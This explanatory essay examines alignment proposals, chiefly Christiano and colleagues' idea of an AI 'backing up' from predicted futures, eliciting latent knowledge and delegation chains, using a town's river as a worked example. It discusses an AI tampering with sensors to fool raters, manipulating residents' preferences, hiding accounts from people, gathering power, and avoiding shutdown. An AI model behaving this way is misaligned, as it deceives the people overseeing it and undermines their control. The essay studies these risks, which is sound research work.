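# Should an AI back up and try another future when it cannot give people what they want?

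## What does it mean for an AI to back up from a future?

Some AI systems plan by predicting what would follow from each possible course of action and carrying out the one whose predicted result scores best. Suppose a town has put such a system in charge of its money, land and water, and the AI is comparing two ten-year plans. Under plan A, it sells the town's rights to a river upstream and spends the proceeds on lower bills and better schools. Under plan B, it keeps the rights, and the schools stay as they are. The AI predicts that people would be happy with plan A for nine years. In the tenth, a drought would set in and residents would ask for the river water, but the AI couldn't give it to them because the buyer would have built a bottling plant on the river and would refuse to sell. So the AI drops that future and examines the one in which it kept the rights.

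*Backing up* is the name for that last step, in which the AI drops a predicted future during planning and examines another. This happens entirely in the AI's calculations, so when the AI backs up, there has been no drought and the town still owns its river.

Every planner more or less backs up in this sense. A chess program, for example, rejects thousands of lines of play before it moves a piece. But there are no rules for judging whether a town is doing well in ten years, as there are for judging who has won a chess game. The AI in the example instead relied on predicting what the residents would ask for and whether they would get it. Whether an AI should plan on that basis is a question in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want.

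### Dropping a plan and undoing an action

An AI can back up from an action only before taking it, so backing up is different from undoing. If the AI had already sold the rights to the river, it could try to buy them back, but that would be a new action with its own price, and the new owner might refuse.

Real actions are often hard to reverse, partly because other people respond to them. The buyer hires staff and signs contracts, and soon he would lose more from a resale than he paid. Some things can't be restored, such as an old forest that has been cut down or a secret that has been told. People change too. If nine years of cheap water led half the town to put in lawns and swimming pools, returning the river would not bring back their old habits. Many other actions are easy to reverse, such as ordering pipes, since the town can cancel the order.

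An AI can also plan again at any time. In year three it can list the futures still open to it and back up from the bad ones, but by then every future on the list begins with the river sold. Backing up therefore helps only if the AI predicts year ten's trouble in year zero. If it doesn't foresee the drought, or foresees it but misjudges what the residents will want, it has no reason to drop plan A before the river is sold.

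*Unwinding* is a kind of backing up in which the AI rejects a predicted future because of something that happened earlier in it. Under a plan C, for example, the residents of year ten might have all the water they ask for, but learn that the AI got it in year two by driving farmers off their land. They may wish it hadn't. If the AI drops plan C because of that wish, it unwinds that future. This too happens before the AI acts, so no real farmer has lost land.

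### The diamond in the vault

To compare plans the AI needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible world a number, higher for better. A plan can lead to more than one world, so the AI weights each world's number by its probability and adds them up:

expected utility of action a = sum over worlds w of P(w | do(a)) × U(w)

Here P(w | do(a)) is the probability of world w if the AI takes action a, and U(w) is the utility of that world. If an action is equally likely to lead to a world with utility 10 or one with utility 2, its expected utility is 6. Much alignment work uses something like this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several training methods based on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model.

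The formula doesn't specify where U comes from. For a short, simple plan, the obvious way to get U is to show a person the predicted result and ask how much they like it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use a guarded diamond to explain how even this can go wrong. They imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery, where an AI operates the machinery to keep thieves away from the diamond. A predictor uses the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

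Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. The predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted the footage. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds, including facts its sensors do not show.

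The natural approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions, on cases where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's information into human terms, and the other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match on the training cases, so training doesn't obviously favour the honest one, and they differ exactly when tampering would fool a person. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had a counterexample to every method they had considered. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution in the worst case, meaning one that works however training shapes the model.

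Most of their report concerns a limited version, *narrow ELK*, which covers facts a person could understand and where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". If somebody has replaced part of Bob's brain with a tiny machine that produces the word, then "he learned it in school" is plainly false, and narrow ELK should detect that. If Alice instead asks for a random number and tiny machines nudge Bob towards 7, narrow ELK may attribute the answer to chance, because Alice never had an explanation for the 7 that could turn out false.

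Because of that tolerance, narrow ELK does not detect subtle manipulation. A person looking at a prediction of themselves a day from now can check that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but can't necessarily tell whether someone clever has talked them into a view they would otherwise reject. In the town, a resident could use narrow ELK to confirm that water really comes out of the taps and that the cheerful people in the predicted footage are her neighbours, not actors. But it would not help her find out whether years of carefully chosen advertisements had made them cheerful.

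### Why nobody today can score year ten

If somebody solved narrow ELK, the town could get honest answers to plain questions about either plan, but it still couldn't score the tenth year, because "How good is this future?" is not a plain question. Christiano and colleagues point out that judging a distant future may take concepts nobody has yet, and give the example of having to assess the moral value of an alien form of life. The town has a more ordinary version of this problem. Its residents haven't decided whether they want to be a farming town or a factory town in ten years, and they may need to live through some of those years to decide well.

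*Indirect normativity* responds to this by defining what an AI should aim at through a process that finds out what people would want, instead of through a list of goals. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from a website of explanatory articles, turns the idea into a utility function, U(w), which is how good the writer would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The writer can't calculate U(w), but the hope is that a capable AI could estimate it well enough to act on.

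The 2021 version stays closer to ordinary life. People alive today judge only the near future and leave later judgements to people living slightly later, who do the same. The AI predicts what all of them would say. In practice it would use rules of thumb instead of playing out each world in detail, but it still has to answer questions about futures it will never bring about, such as what a person would say next week if the AI did one thing today and another tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues are not sure it is reasonable to ask this of a model. They find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly.

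They do not expect the AI to foresee people's later wishes in detail, and they don't think it needs to. An AI that doesn't know what people will want can still collect *flexible influence*, meaning money, security, knowledge and other resources that serve many aims, so that people can decide later how to use them. The river rights, for example, would serve a farming town or a factory town, and a town that wanted neither farms nor factories could sell them. The better schools are also flexible to some degree, which is part of why the choice between the plans isn't trivial. A reply in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes the aim in similar terms: the AI gives people the time and safety to work out what they want, and keeps options open in the meantime.

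This depends on Christiano and colleagues' stated assumption that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy without much difficulty while it also pursues complicated plans to gain influence. That may not hold everywhere, since a poor enough town might have to close its clinic to keep its river.

### Where the question comes from

Christiano (2012) had already tried to write such a goal down precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He took the term "indirect normativity" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He claimed that his formalisation was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

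The 2021 version appeared in an appendix to the ELK report, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It contains an early form of the idea of backing up. Someone later in the series of people may find themselves in a bad situation, for example because the AI has no way to get them food for the night, and would prefer that the AI had decided differently at some earlier point. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to use that information when it chooses what to do now. They say this introduces significant complexities, which they do not work out.

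When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released the report, it invited questions in *ARC's first technical report*. One forum reader asked what the new utility function offered that the 2012 one had not. The question was addressed to the inventor of the 2012 version, so the replies are almost certainly Christiano's. He explained that the old definition was in effect a computer program that would output the utility if it ran for an extremely long time. An AI capable enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about such a program, which also involved hypothetical people living in conditions very unlike real ones. The new definition needs only predictions about people living in the real world under an AI's protection.

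The reader then asked Christiano how an AI could get useful advice for today from a person in the far future, who would be thinking about their own life and problems. Christiano answered that, ideally, the AI would ask each person what they want their own future to look like, rather than asking for advice. If the AI could not deliver this as well as it could have in some other future, it would "back up" and explore a different one. The people in the dropped future would never have to judge their situation as a whole, or know that the AI was about to drop it. He said he doubted the strong form of this could work.

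The proposal involves two incentives, and the first is to gather resources. An AI that drops futures in which it cannot give people what they ask for has a reason, from the start, to acquire things like the river rights, because the residents may need them.

The second is to manipulate the residents, reaching a high score by changing what they ask for. The AI might sell the river and spend some of the money on persuading people to like brown lawns and short showers, so that nobody complains in year ten. Christiano and colleagues warn that making people very happy with an outcome may be much easier than keeping their options open, which can require earning money in a competitive economy. They propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the AI scores a future by the judgement of an *evaluator* who does not live in it, rather than by the judgement of its *inhabitants*. Residents who had been persuaded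 to like brown lawns would then have no say in the score of their own future.

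## Whose judgement decides whether a future is good?

Somebody else then has to score that future. In the 2021 proposal, this is the last person in a *delegation chain*, a series of people, each slightly later than the one before, in which each chooses whom to trust with the next judgement. Christiano and colleagues define the chain in an appendix to their report. They wanted to show that honest answers to plain questions, which is all that narrow ELK would provide, might be enough to define a goal for a very capable AI. They don't claim that the definition is precise or even necessarily desirable.

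### The question for today

The chain starts with a person alive now, and the AI asks that person only about the next 24 hours. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI is deciding whether to lock somebody's door. Each choice leads to a slightly different version of that person tomorrow, and nobody tries to predict the effects ten years from now. The person asks plain questions about both versions, such as whether they have eaten, and says which one they would rather trust with the next judgement. If one version missed a meal and the other was fed, the person would obviously choose the fed one.

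Most people would choose a near-future version of themselves, because someone who has changed very little since yesterday is easy to trust. But a person who is about to die, or who thinks a friend would decide more wisely, can choose somebody else, although they may want to think for longer first. The person doesn't have to come up with every question alone. Two AI systems could debate which candidate deserves more trust, provided that each ultimately supports its argument with answers obtained through ELK.

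Plain questions may be enough for a choice this small. Christiano and colleagues argue that in a world that is going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and safe. If the AI can't give a clear answer to "Am I still alive tomorrow?", the person can pick another candidate future without finding out what went wrong.

### Three links in the town

Suppose a resident called Ruth starts the chain on a Monday evening, while the town's AI is deciding whether to sign the contract to sell the river.

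The AI predicts many possible Ruths for Tuesday evening. In one future it immediately signs the sale of the town's river, and a protest outside Ruth's window keeps her awake all night. In another it waits, and she sleeps well and goes to a public meeting where an engineer explains the town's drought records. Monday's Ruth asks whether the meeting really happened and whether anyone threatened her there. The answers satisfy her, so she picks the Ruth who went to the meeting. Her choice only settles whose opinion counts next. It doesn't oblige the AI to wait, and nobody has yet asked Ruth whether the town should sell the river.

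That Tuesday Ruth makes the next choice. She doesn't exist yet and may never, so the AI has to predict what she would say. At the meeting she learned that the drought records go back eighty years, and she would like to read them. She picks a Wednesday Ruth who took the day off to read them, from among those the AI can imagine.

Wednesday's Ruth has read the records but can't follow the statistics. She asks whether the bottling company has offered the town's water manager a job, and then picks him, as he would be on Thursday, rather than picking herself again.

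The AI continues this way, through people who know more and have had longer to think, until it reaches someone with firm views about the distant future. This might be a resident twelve years from now who has lived through a drought and made up her mind about farms and factories. The AI predicts how much she would like each option, signing the contract on Monday night or waiting, and chooses the one she would like more.

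### The definition in symbols

Write H₀ for the person alive now and D for everyone the AI can find in the futures it is considering. Let T(h, d) stand for how far person h would trust person d with the next judgement, after asking about d. In a world without chance, the definition has two lines:

Hₙ₊₁ = the person d in D for whom T(Hₙ, d) is highest

chosen action = the action a that H_limit would like most

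H_limit is whoever the AI arrives at after repeating the first line for a long time. The name suggests that the series converges, but Christiano and colleagues don't prove that it does. A cautious person might prefer a bolder successor, who might prefer a more cautious one, and then the result would depend on where the AI stopped.

Everyone in the chain picks from the same set D, so Tuesday's Ruth may choose somebody in a future that can no longer follow from her own Tuesday, such as one where the AI did something different on Monday.

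The real world does contain chance, so Ruth can't choose a single Tuesday. She has to choose a probability distribution over people, and the natural reading is that each action the AI could take comes with one. If signing the contract gives a 70% chance of a quiet Tuesday and a 30% chance of a lawsuit, she takes both or neither. The next link then starts from a mixture of Ruths, and Christiano and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the highest expected utility as judged by a random member of that mixture:

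Hₜ₊₁ = the distribution μ with the highest average of u(h, μ), where h is drawn at random from Hₜ

Here u(h, μ) is how highly person h would rate leaving the next judgement to someone drawn from μ. Suppose the Ruths with a quiet Tuesday would rate option A 6 and option B 5, while the Ruths with a lawsuit would rate them 0 and 4. The averages are 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 for A and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 for B, so the AI takes B, although most of the possible Ruths prefer A. Averaging only makes sense if a 6 means the same thing to every Ruth. If the Ruths with a lawsuit tended to use bigger numbers, they would get more influence for no good reason. Christiano and colleagues say such questions about combining judgements are not straightforward, though they believe people can resolve them.

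### What the last person scores

In the simple version, H_limit scores an action that the AI could take now, rather than a whole future. Arbital's essay on indirect decision theory similarly defines a function U′(a) alongside U(w), which scores worlds. U′(a) is how good the writer would judge action a to be after an idealised process of reflection. Actions are easier to judge than worlds, which are so large that people might have to become very different from who they are today before they could judge one.

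The reflection behind U′ also doesn't need to be wiser than the AI. Suppose selling the river would have a good effect in year thirty that the AI can't foresee. A wiser judge might approve of the sale because of that effect, but the AI can't act on approval it can't predict. The chain replaces the idealised reflection with ordinary people living through ordinary days, and the same limit applies to them.

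Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that the simple version is incomplete, and that each person in the chain should help to choose both the next person and the world, according to how much they like what is happening around them. Tuesday's Ruth would then count her sleepless night against signing the contract, instead of leaving the whole verdict to someone twelve years later. This is more humane, but no single person would decide whether a future is good, and the footnote doesn't give the weights for each person's judgement. If a bad night in year zero counted as much as a drought in year ten, the AI would put too much effort into keeping the streets quiet. If the bad night counted for nothing, the AI could make Ruth miserable for years to get a good verdict at the end.

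They also write as though the AI serves one person, and say that the discussion applies almost word for word to a firm, a group of friends or a neighbourhood. This seems hasty. A farmer and a shopkeeper would make different choices at the first link of the chain, so the town needs a way to combine their choices before the chain can start. If it takes a vote, the winning side's delegate chooses the next delegate, and the losing side may soon have no say. The town could instead run a separate chain for each resident, but it would still have to combine thousands of verdicts at the end.

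### Small mistakes in a long chain

A chain with one link a day needs about 3,650 links to reach year ten. If each link had a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake, and nobody corrected any mistakes, the chance of reaching year ten without one would be 0.999 to the power of 3,650, or about 2.6%.

People do correct mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues have a good reply to this worry. They compare the chain to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing water to a fire, and point out that human life already works this way. Every day people make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope that they will eventually reach good conclusions depends on thousands of these handovers. People in the chain can be as cautious about changing as they would be without an AI. If they think a machine would judge better, they can delegate to it. And if later generations can't work out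 what to do, even with all the tools they could build, it is hard to see who could.

The comparison with ordinary life leaves out the search. Ruth ordinarily gets one Tuesday, but in the chain she chooses from every Tuesday the AI can think of. Suppose there are a thousand. In 999 of them she is about as sensible as she is now, and in the other she has picked up a mistaken idea that makes her seem unusually calm and sure of herself. Chance would give her that Tuesday one time in a thousand, but she gets it every time if she always picks the most impressive candidate.

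In another footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention adverse selection, the danger that the person somebody picks is unusually likely to choose badly. They say that a spread of people may then be better than a single favourite. If Ruth drew at random from the thousand, her risk would fall back to one in a thousand. But she would also be as likely to get a hungry Ruth as a fed one, so she would have to discard the clearly bad Tuesdays first and draw from those that look about equally good.

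The chain also depends on the people in it being basically reasonable and content to wait. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would accept a future in which AI systems mostly do the basics, by today's moral standards, until later people have figured out what is good. For the town, that would mean keeping the clinic open and the river clean without yet turning the valley over to factories. But some choices can't be postponed. If the bottling company's offer expires on Friday, doing nothing until then also affects what happens to the river.

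### The simulated judge of 2012

Christiano's 2012 formalisation used a much stranger judge, a virtual version of a real person. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide written for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the method. Somebody collects very detailed data about the person, and the simplest mathematical system that would match the data counts as the virtual version. This virtual person gets a lot of computing power and can copy himself. Whatever he would finally report as his values becomes the AI's goal.

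Nobody has to carry out this computation. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. This specifies n exactly, though nobody could count that far. The hope was that a capable AI could estimate the virtual person's answer as a mathematician can estimate n.

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who also asked about the two versions in the forum thread, had worried in 2012 that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such a vast program. This worry was one of Christiano's reasons for replacing this definition. He wanted the new one to require only easy predictions about people and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI must be able to make anyway.

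A lesser concern was that the virtual person's unreal surroundings might lead him to bad conclusions, or just different ones from ours. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives an example. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, so it seems sensible to leave hunger out of the virtual person. But a capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others, so leaving it out could be a disaster. Whoever builds the model has to make many such decisions, and each could change the answer reached after centuries of simulated thought. As the paper puts it, the value judgements are still there, hidden in decisions about implementation.

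The delegation chain largely avoids the trouble with hunger, because Ruth has a body and the AI only has to predict people much like those it already knows. It doesn't avoid the same post's second complaint, that the question "what is right and wrong?" has turned into "how long do we run the simulation?" Someone still has to decide how long each link lasts and how many links there are, and few people have strong intuitions about whether H_limit should live in year twelve or year twelve hundred.

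Christiano's remaining reason concerned the limits of ELK. A realistic solution could probably get a model to report facts about the world around it, but he doubted that it would extend to mathematical facts far too complicated for people to derive. To trust an AI's claim about what the virtual person would report, people would need some argument that the virtual person behaves like a real one, and they would be relying on AI-assisted people to construct that argument. Christiano thought that one might as well define the goal through the reasoning of those AI-assisted people.

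He gave up isolation from the AI in the exchange. The virtual person of 2012 lives in a sealed computation, so the AI has no ordinary way to choose what that person reads or whom they meet, but everyone in the delegation chain lives in a future that depends on what the AI does.

### People in improbable futures

Wei Dai doubted that the new version needed only easy predictions. Each person in the chain may choose somebody in any future the AI is considering, including one it thinks very unlikely. An AI can seek power well even if it predicts only the likely futures accurately. If the chosen person lives in an unlikely future with surroundings the AI has no experience of, its predictions about the people there could be wrong.

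A few links are enough to cause this. Suppose each person picks a successor who had a one-in-ten stroke of luck, such as an unexpected inheritance or a chance meeting with a brilliant teacher. If these strokes of luck are independent, the AI is trying to predict someone from a one-in-a-thousand future after three links, and from a one-in-a-billion future after nine.

Christiano replied that he had in mind people very similar to those who will actually exist in the world the AI brings about, and ideally indistinguishable from them. Very alien people scared him because they would be hard for the AI to reason about, might behave strangely, and would be harder to satisfy just by following their wishes. He added that the AI would in any case reason about people in the chain very abstractly.

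This describes the chain he wants, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. T(h, d) measures how much one person trusts another, and it isn't reduced when d lives in an improbable future. Choosing distributions solves part of the problem, because Ruth must then choose an action together with all the Tuesdays it might lead to and can't pick out the lucky ones.

But a future can also be improbable because the AI is unlikely to choose it. Suppose the AI is almost sure that it will keep the river. It still needs a rough idea of life beside the bottling plant to know that it should reject the sale. The chain may pass through a resident of that town, and a rough idea probably doesn't include which of her neighbours she would trust after twelve years there. Abstract reasoning can fill the gap when the question is easy. The AI can be confident that people beside the plant want water, but that tells it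 little about whom they would choose to think for them.

### Does an unaligned AI face the same problem?

Even if the AI could predict each person well, it would have to reason about a person who chooses a person who chooses a person, and so on for thousands of steps. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is less of a burden than it seems. They imagine a competing AI that is unaligned, meaning that it pursues its own goals against people's interests. To succeed over a long period, it must gather resources for its future copies, which will use them to gather more for later copies, and this is also a long recursion. If the town's AI is as smart as its competitor, it should cope equally well, and the only extra work is to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

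The argument doesn't require the AI to be good at this in an absolute sense. If no AI can plan far enough ahead to gain lasting influence, Christiano and colleagues are content for the aligned AI to focus on the near term too. It needs to look into the distant future only if something else is doing so and working against people.

The two recursions differ in an important way, however. Take an unaligned AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and suppose that all its copies want the same. Its reasoning has this form:

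value of a situation now = highest expected value of the situation that comes next

value of the final situation = number of paperclips

Every copy of the paperclip-making AI uses the same measure of success, so the AI can skip most of the steps. More money and more factories now will mean more paperclips later, whichever copy is in charge. In the delegation chain, the measure can change at every link, because Ruth, the water manager and the resident of year twelve each judge by their own standards. The town's AI has to predict both the resources and how the standards will change.

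An unaligned AI arguably can't take its successors' goals for granted either. If it designs a smarter successor, it has to check whether the successor will still aim to make paperclips, much as Ruth has to ask about her Tuesday self. Christiano and colleagues note that a learned model may face the alignment problem for new kinds of AI. But the unaligned AI aims to keep its goal the same, and it can copy itself exactly or test a successor against a written record of the goal. Ruth has no such record, and she doesn't want to stay exactly the same, because the purpose of the chain is for people to learn something along the way.

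The town's AI can still use the paperclip maker's shortcut for much of its work. Christiano and colleagues expect it to know that later people will be unhappy if they have lost all power over their own affairs, which gives it a reason against selling the river. That knowledge isn't enough to choose between two futures that leave the town equally rich and secure but with different people in it. For example, the AI might be able to help open either an agricultural college, after which the town's children grow up wanting to farm, or an engineering college, after which they grow up wanting to build things. Each path is a series of small, harmless days, and each could end with somebody who is glad it went that way. An unaligned AI's skill at gathering resources doesn't help with this choice, because both futures have the same resources.

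So the argument works for gathering influence, where the two AIs share a problem, but is much weaker for deciding what people should become. Christiano and colleagues do include working out how people want to change in the extra work. They hope it won't be too hard, but give little evidence either way.

### What has happened since

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to cover the subject in much more detail in future articles. No such article seems to have appeared, from ARC or anyone else, and Christiano's replies in the forum thread are still the closest thing to a follow-up. Even *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, published almost two years after the ELK report, criticises only the 2012 version.

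ARC's reason for working on the chain may explain some of this. Christiano told Wei Dai that the exercise was mostly meant to clarify what kind of answers ELK has to provide, and whether narrow ELK could be useful on its own or only as a step towards something more ambitious. ARC took it far enough to feel more confident about working on narrow ELK.

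## When would the AI back up, and why does that lead it to gather resources?

Christiano's replies to Wei Dai go beyond the ELK report on what the AI should do about people who end up somewhere it can't help them.

In the ideal version, each person speaks only about their own future. Answering the AI is then a bit like giving it its next instructions, except that the person judges futures the AI could bring about instead of naming things for it to do. A resident in year twelve would say what she wants from year thirteen, without having to decide whether the contract for the river was a mistake.

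The AI may already be in a hopeless position when it gets to the resident of year twelve. Suppose it has spent twelve years keeping the streets clean while a mining firm bought up all the water in the valley. The resident can judge her options well and pick the best year thirteen on offer, but every one of them is dry because her choice comes too late to stop the firm.

Christiano expects the AI to back up most obviously at the very end, when people know what they want and ask for it, but the AI cannot achieve it. The AI can also back up earlier, if it never became strong enough to defend people, or because people work out what they want gradually. Residents will ask for a bridge in year four and a bigger clinic in year seven, so the AI can fall short at any time, even while it is still building up influence.

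He adds that people get into this position only if they can't tell along the way that things are going badly. If Tuesday's Ruth could see that the AI was failing to gather what the town would need, she would choose a Wednesday in a better-supplied future, and the chain would never reach the dry town.

### The rule for backing up

Since people may not notice in time, Christiano has the AI check for them, and back up if it could have served people more effectively in some other future. He gives the rule in words, but a simple version in symbols is:

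s(f) = the share of people's wishes in future f that the AI could meet in f

back up from f if s(g) > s(f) for some other available future g

The AI compares futures with each other rather than with a fixed standard. It would drop a future where it could meet 90% of people's wishes if it found one where it could meet 95%, and it would keep a future where it could meet only 10% if every alternative was worse. (Christiano says it becomes clear that the situation is bad when the AI fails people in every world.) So the AI keeps backing up until it has the best-scoring future it can find.

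### Ten wishes in year ten

In an example with invented figures, the town's AI compares two ten-year plans, "gather" and "idle". Under gather, it keeps the river rights, saves money every year and buys some land. Under idle, it only keeps the clinic open and the streets clean.

In year ten, the residents of either future would ask for the same ten things, which count equally. Three, such as longer library hours, need few resources, and the AI could provide them under either plan. Five, such as water during a drought and a flood wall, need resources that the AI has only under the gather plan. The AI can't provide the last two, warmer winters and an end to all quarrels between neighbours, under either plan.

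| Plan | Cheap wishes met | Costly wishes met | Impossible wishes met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 |
| Idle | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.3 |

The AI therefore backs up from idle. Its incentive to gather is the difference between the scores:

incentive to gather = s(gather) − s(idle) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

The entire 0.5 comes from the five costly wishes. The AI has no reason to save up for longer library hours, which it can provide anyway, or for warmer winters, which it can never provide. If the residents of idle had somehow given their town a score of 0.8 too, the AI would have no incentive to save up.

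The AI can have an incentive to gather resources even when gathering will probably fail. Suppose that failure would leave it with fewer resources than if it had never tried, and able to meet only two wishes out of ten. If this happens with probability q, the expected score of gather is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q. That is above 0.3 whenever q is below 5/6, so the AI would gather even with a four-in-five chance of failure, which many residents would call reckless.

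The example also counts only the wishes of year ten, but saving money means meeting fewer wishes before then. Suppose the AI could meet 90% of people's wishes in each of the first nine years under idle but only 70% under gather. Averaged over ten years, idle scores 0.84 and gather scores 0.71, so the AI backs up from gather. But if the conditions of year ten last for four years or more, gather scores higher again. How much the AI gathers depends heavily on how far ahead it looks and how it weighs one year against another, and Christiano's rule doesn't specify either.

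### Why people shouldn't know

The example assumes that the residents of idle would ask for all ten things. They might ask for fewer if they knew how little the AI had, just as few people ask a bankrupt council for a flood wall. If they asked only for the three things it could provide, idle would score 1, and the AI would never learn that the town was short of anything.

Christiano also worries about what would happen if residents understood the rule. They would realise that an unmet wish could make the AI drop their future, and that they would then never exist. Someone thinking mainly about her own life would have a good reason to claim she was satisfied.

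So he hopes that people don't know whether the AI has put them in a good position. They say what they want to happen, and the AI works out whether it can bring that about.

But he doubts that this can work in its strong form, because people may become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. For example, a resident who asks for a flood wall and doesn't get one will probably look at the town's accounts. She could also read about the rule, which has been on a public forum since 2021.

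The delegation chain makes this worse because it is supposed to lead to well-informed people, who are the most likely to find out that the AI has no reserves. The AI could hide the accounts from them, but then it would be choosing what they know about their own town, and they would surely object if they found out. It could instead follow what they would have asked for before they learned the truth, but that would lose some of the wisdom the chain was meant to collect. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle the problem.

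### Competing for influence

The AI has to hurry because the mining firm also wants the valley's water. If nobody else wanted it, the AI could gather it slowly, or buy some only when the residents asked. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is about whether people can keep up with a competitor that is an unaligned AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence.

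The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt, and the two players are otherwise in the same position. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy himself. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano uses the idea much more loosely. He treats influencing the future, as a crude approximation, as a game in which players with equal power have equal prospects.

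Suppose the mining firm has an unaligned AI that cares only about extracting ore, and it buys water because mines need it. The town's AI can see that water is worth having without caring about ore, so it can buy water too and hold it for whatever the residents decide. If the assumption is true and the town starts with 60% of the valley's wealth, the town should end up with roughly 60% of the influence over the valley's future.

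In the comments, Christiano said he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai thought people were really aiming to make the assumption true. He said this goal makes sense only if it isn't too hard to reach and flexible influence would get people most of what they want. The second condition could fail if time is short, because influence that arrives too late is worth little. If either condition fails, he thought, it might be better to seek a large enough lead to stop anyone from creating an unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to coordinate.

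His main objection was that an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to the user's mistakes, which an unaligned competitor can exploit. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, and people can hardly copy a strategy they don't understand. If Ruth can't see why the town should buy an empty field above an aquifer, an AI that defers to her will let the mining firm buy it instead.

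Christiano replied that he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which is broader than wanting to start a car company. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had used far narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano assumed narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

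Christiano answered that the narrow examples described one step in training. The AI that people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would include everything that unaligned AIs know. He also said he used "preferences" to mean what people would want on reflection. A user may not know which resources will help and still want the AI to accumulate them. This reduces the conflict, but what Ruth would want on reflection still differs from what she says today. Another commenter, riceissa, thought the current user would often end up unhappy.

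The 2021 idea of backing up gives a more definite account of how the AI could act on such a preference. The AI predicts that the residents of year ten will ask for water and that it can provide the water only if it owns the field, so it backs up from futures in which it didn't buy the field. It buys the field because of a wish that somebody will have later, and Ruth doesn't have to understand why the field matters.

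That doesn't protect the town from its own choices. Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The residents could vote to let the mining firm's AI manage the river, and an AI that defers to them would have to allow it.

### Why the incentive could be dangerous

Ruth has allowed an AI to buy things for reasons she can't follow. Many researchers consider this behaviour a danger sign, because an AI with a harmful goal would have a reason to buy the same things.

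Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give this worry some mathematical support in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines how likely each next state is. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy specifies the agent's action in each state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy would get the agent more reward over time.

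They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, and V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s if its reward function were R. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in the starting state, which the agent can't control. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

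Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state always gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it can choose the higher of the two rewards, and its POWER rises to 2/3.

An action can be optimal for most reward functions simply because it leaves more outcomes possible. Suppose selling the river can lead only to a bottling town, while keeping it can lead to a farming town or a factory town. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three towns, each representing a different goal. In four of them, the farming or factory town has the highest value, so keeping the river is the better choice for most of these goals.

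Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, under some further conditions on how the states connect, swapping the rewards of matching states turns each reward function that favours the smaller set into a partner that favours the larger one. Reward functions that favour the smaller set are therefore never in the majority.

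Another of their results covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of lasting outcomes, and tend not to stay in any particular state forever. An agent usually can't leave the state of being switched off, so avoiding that state is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts tends to be optimal even for reward functions that have nothing to do with the game's score, because a player who stays alive can do more.

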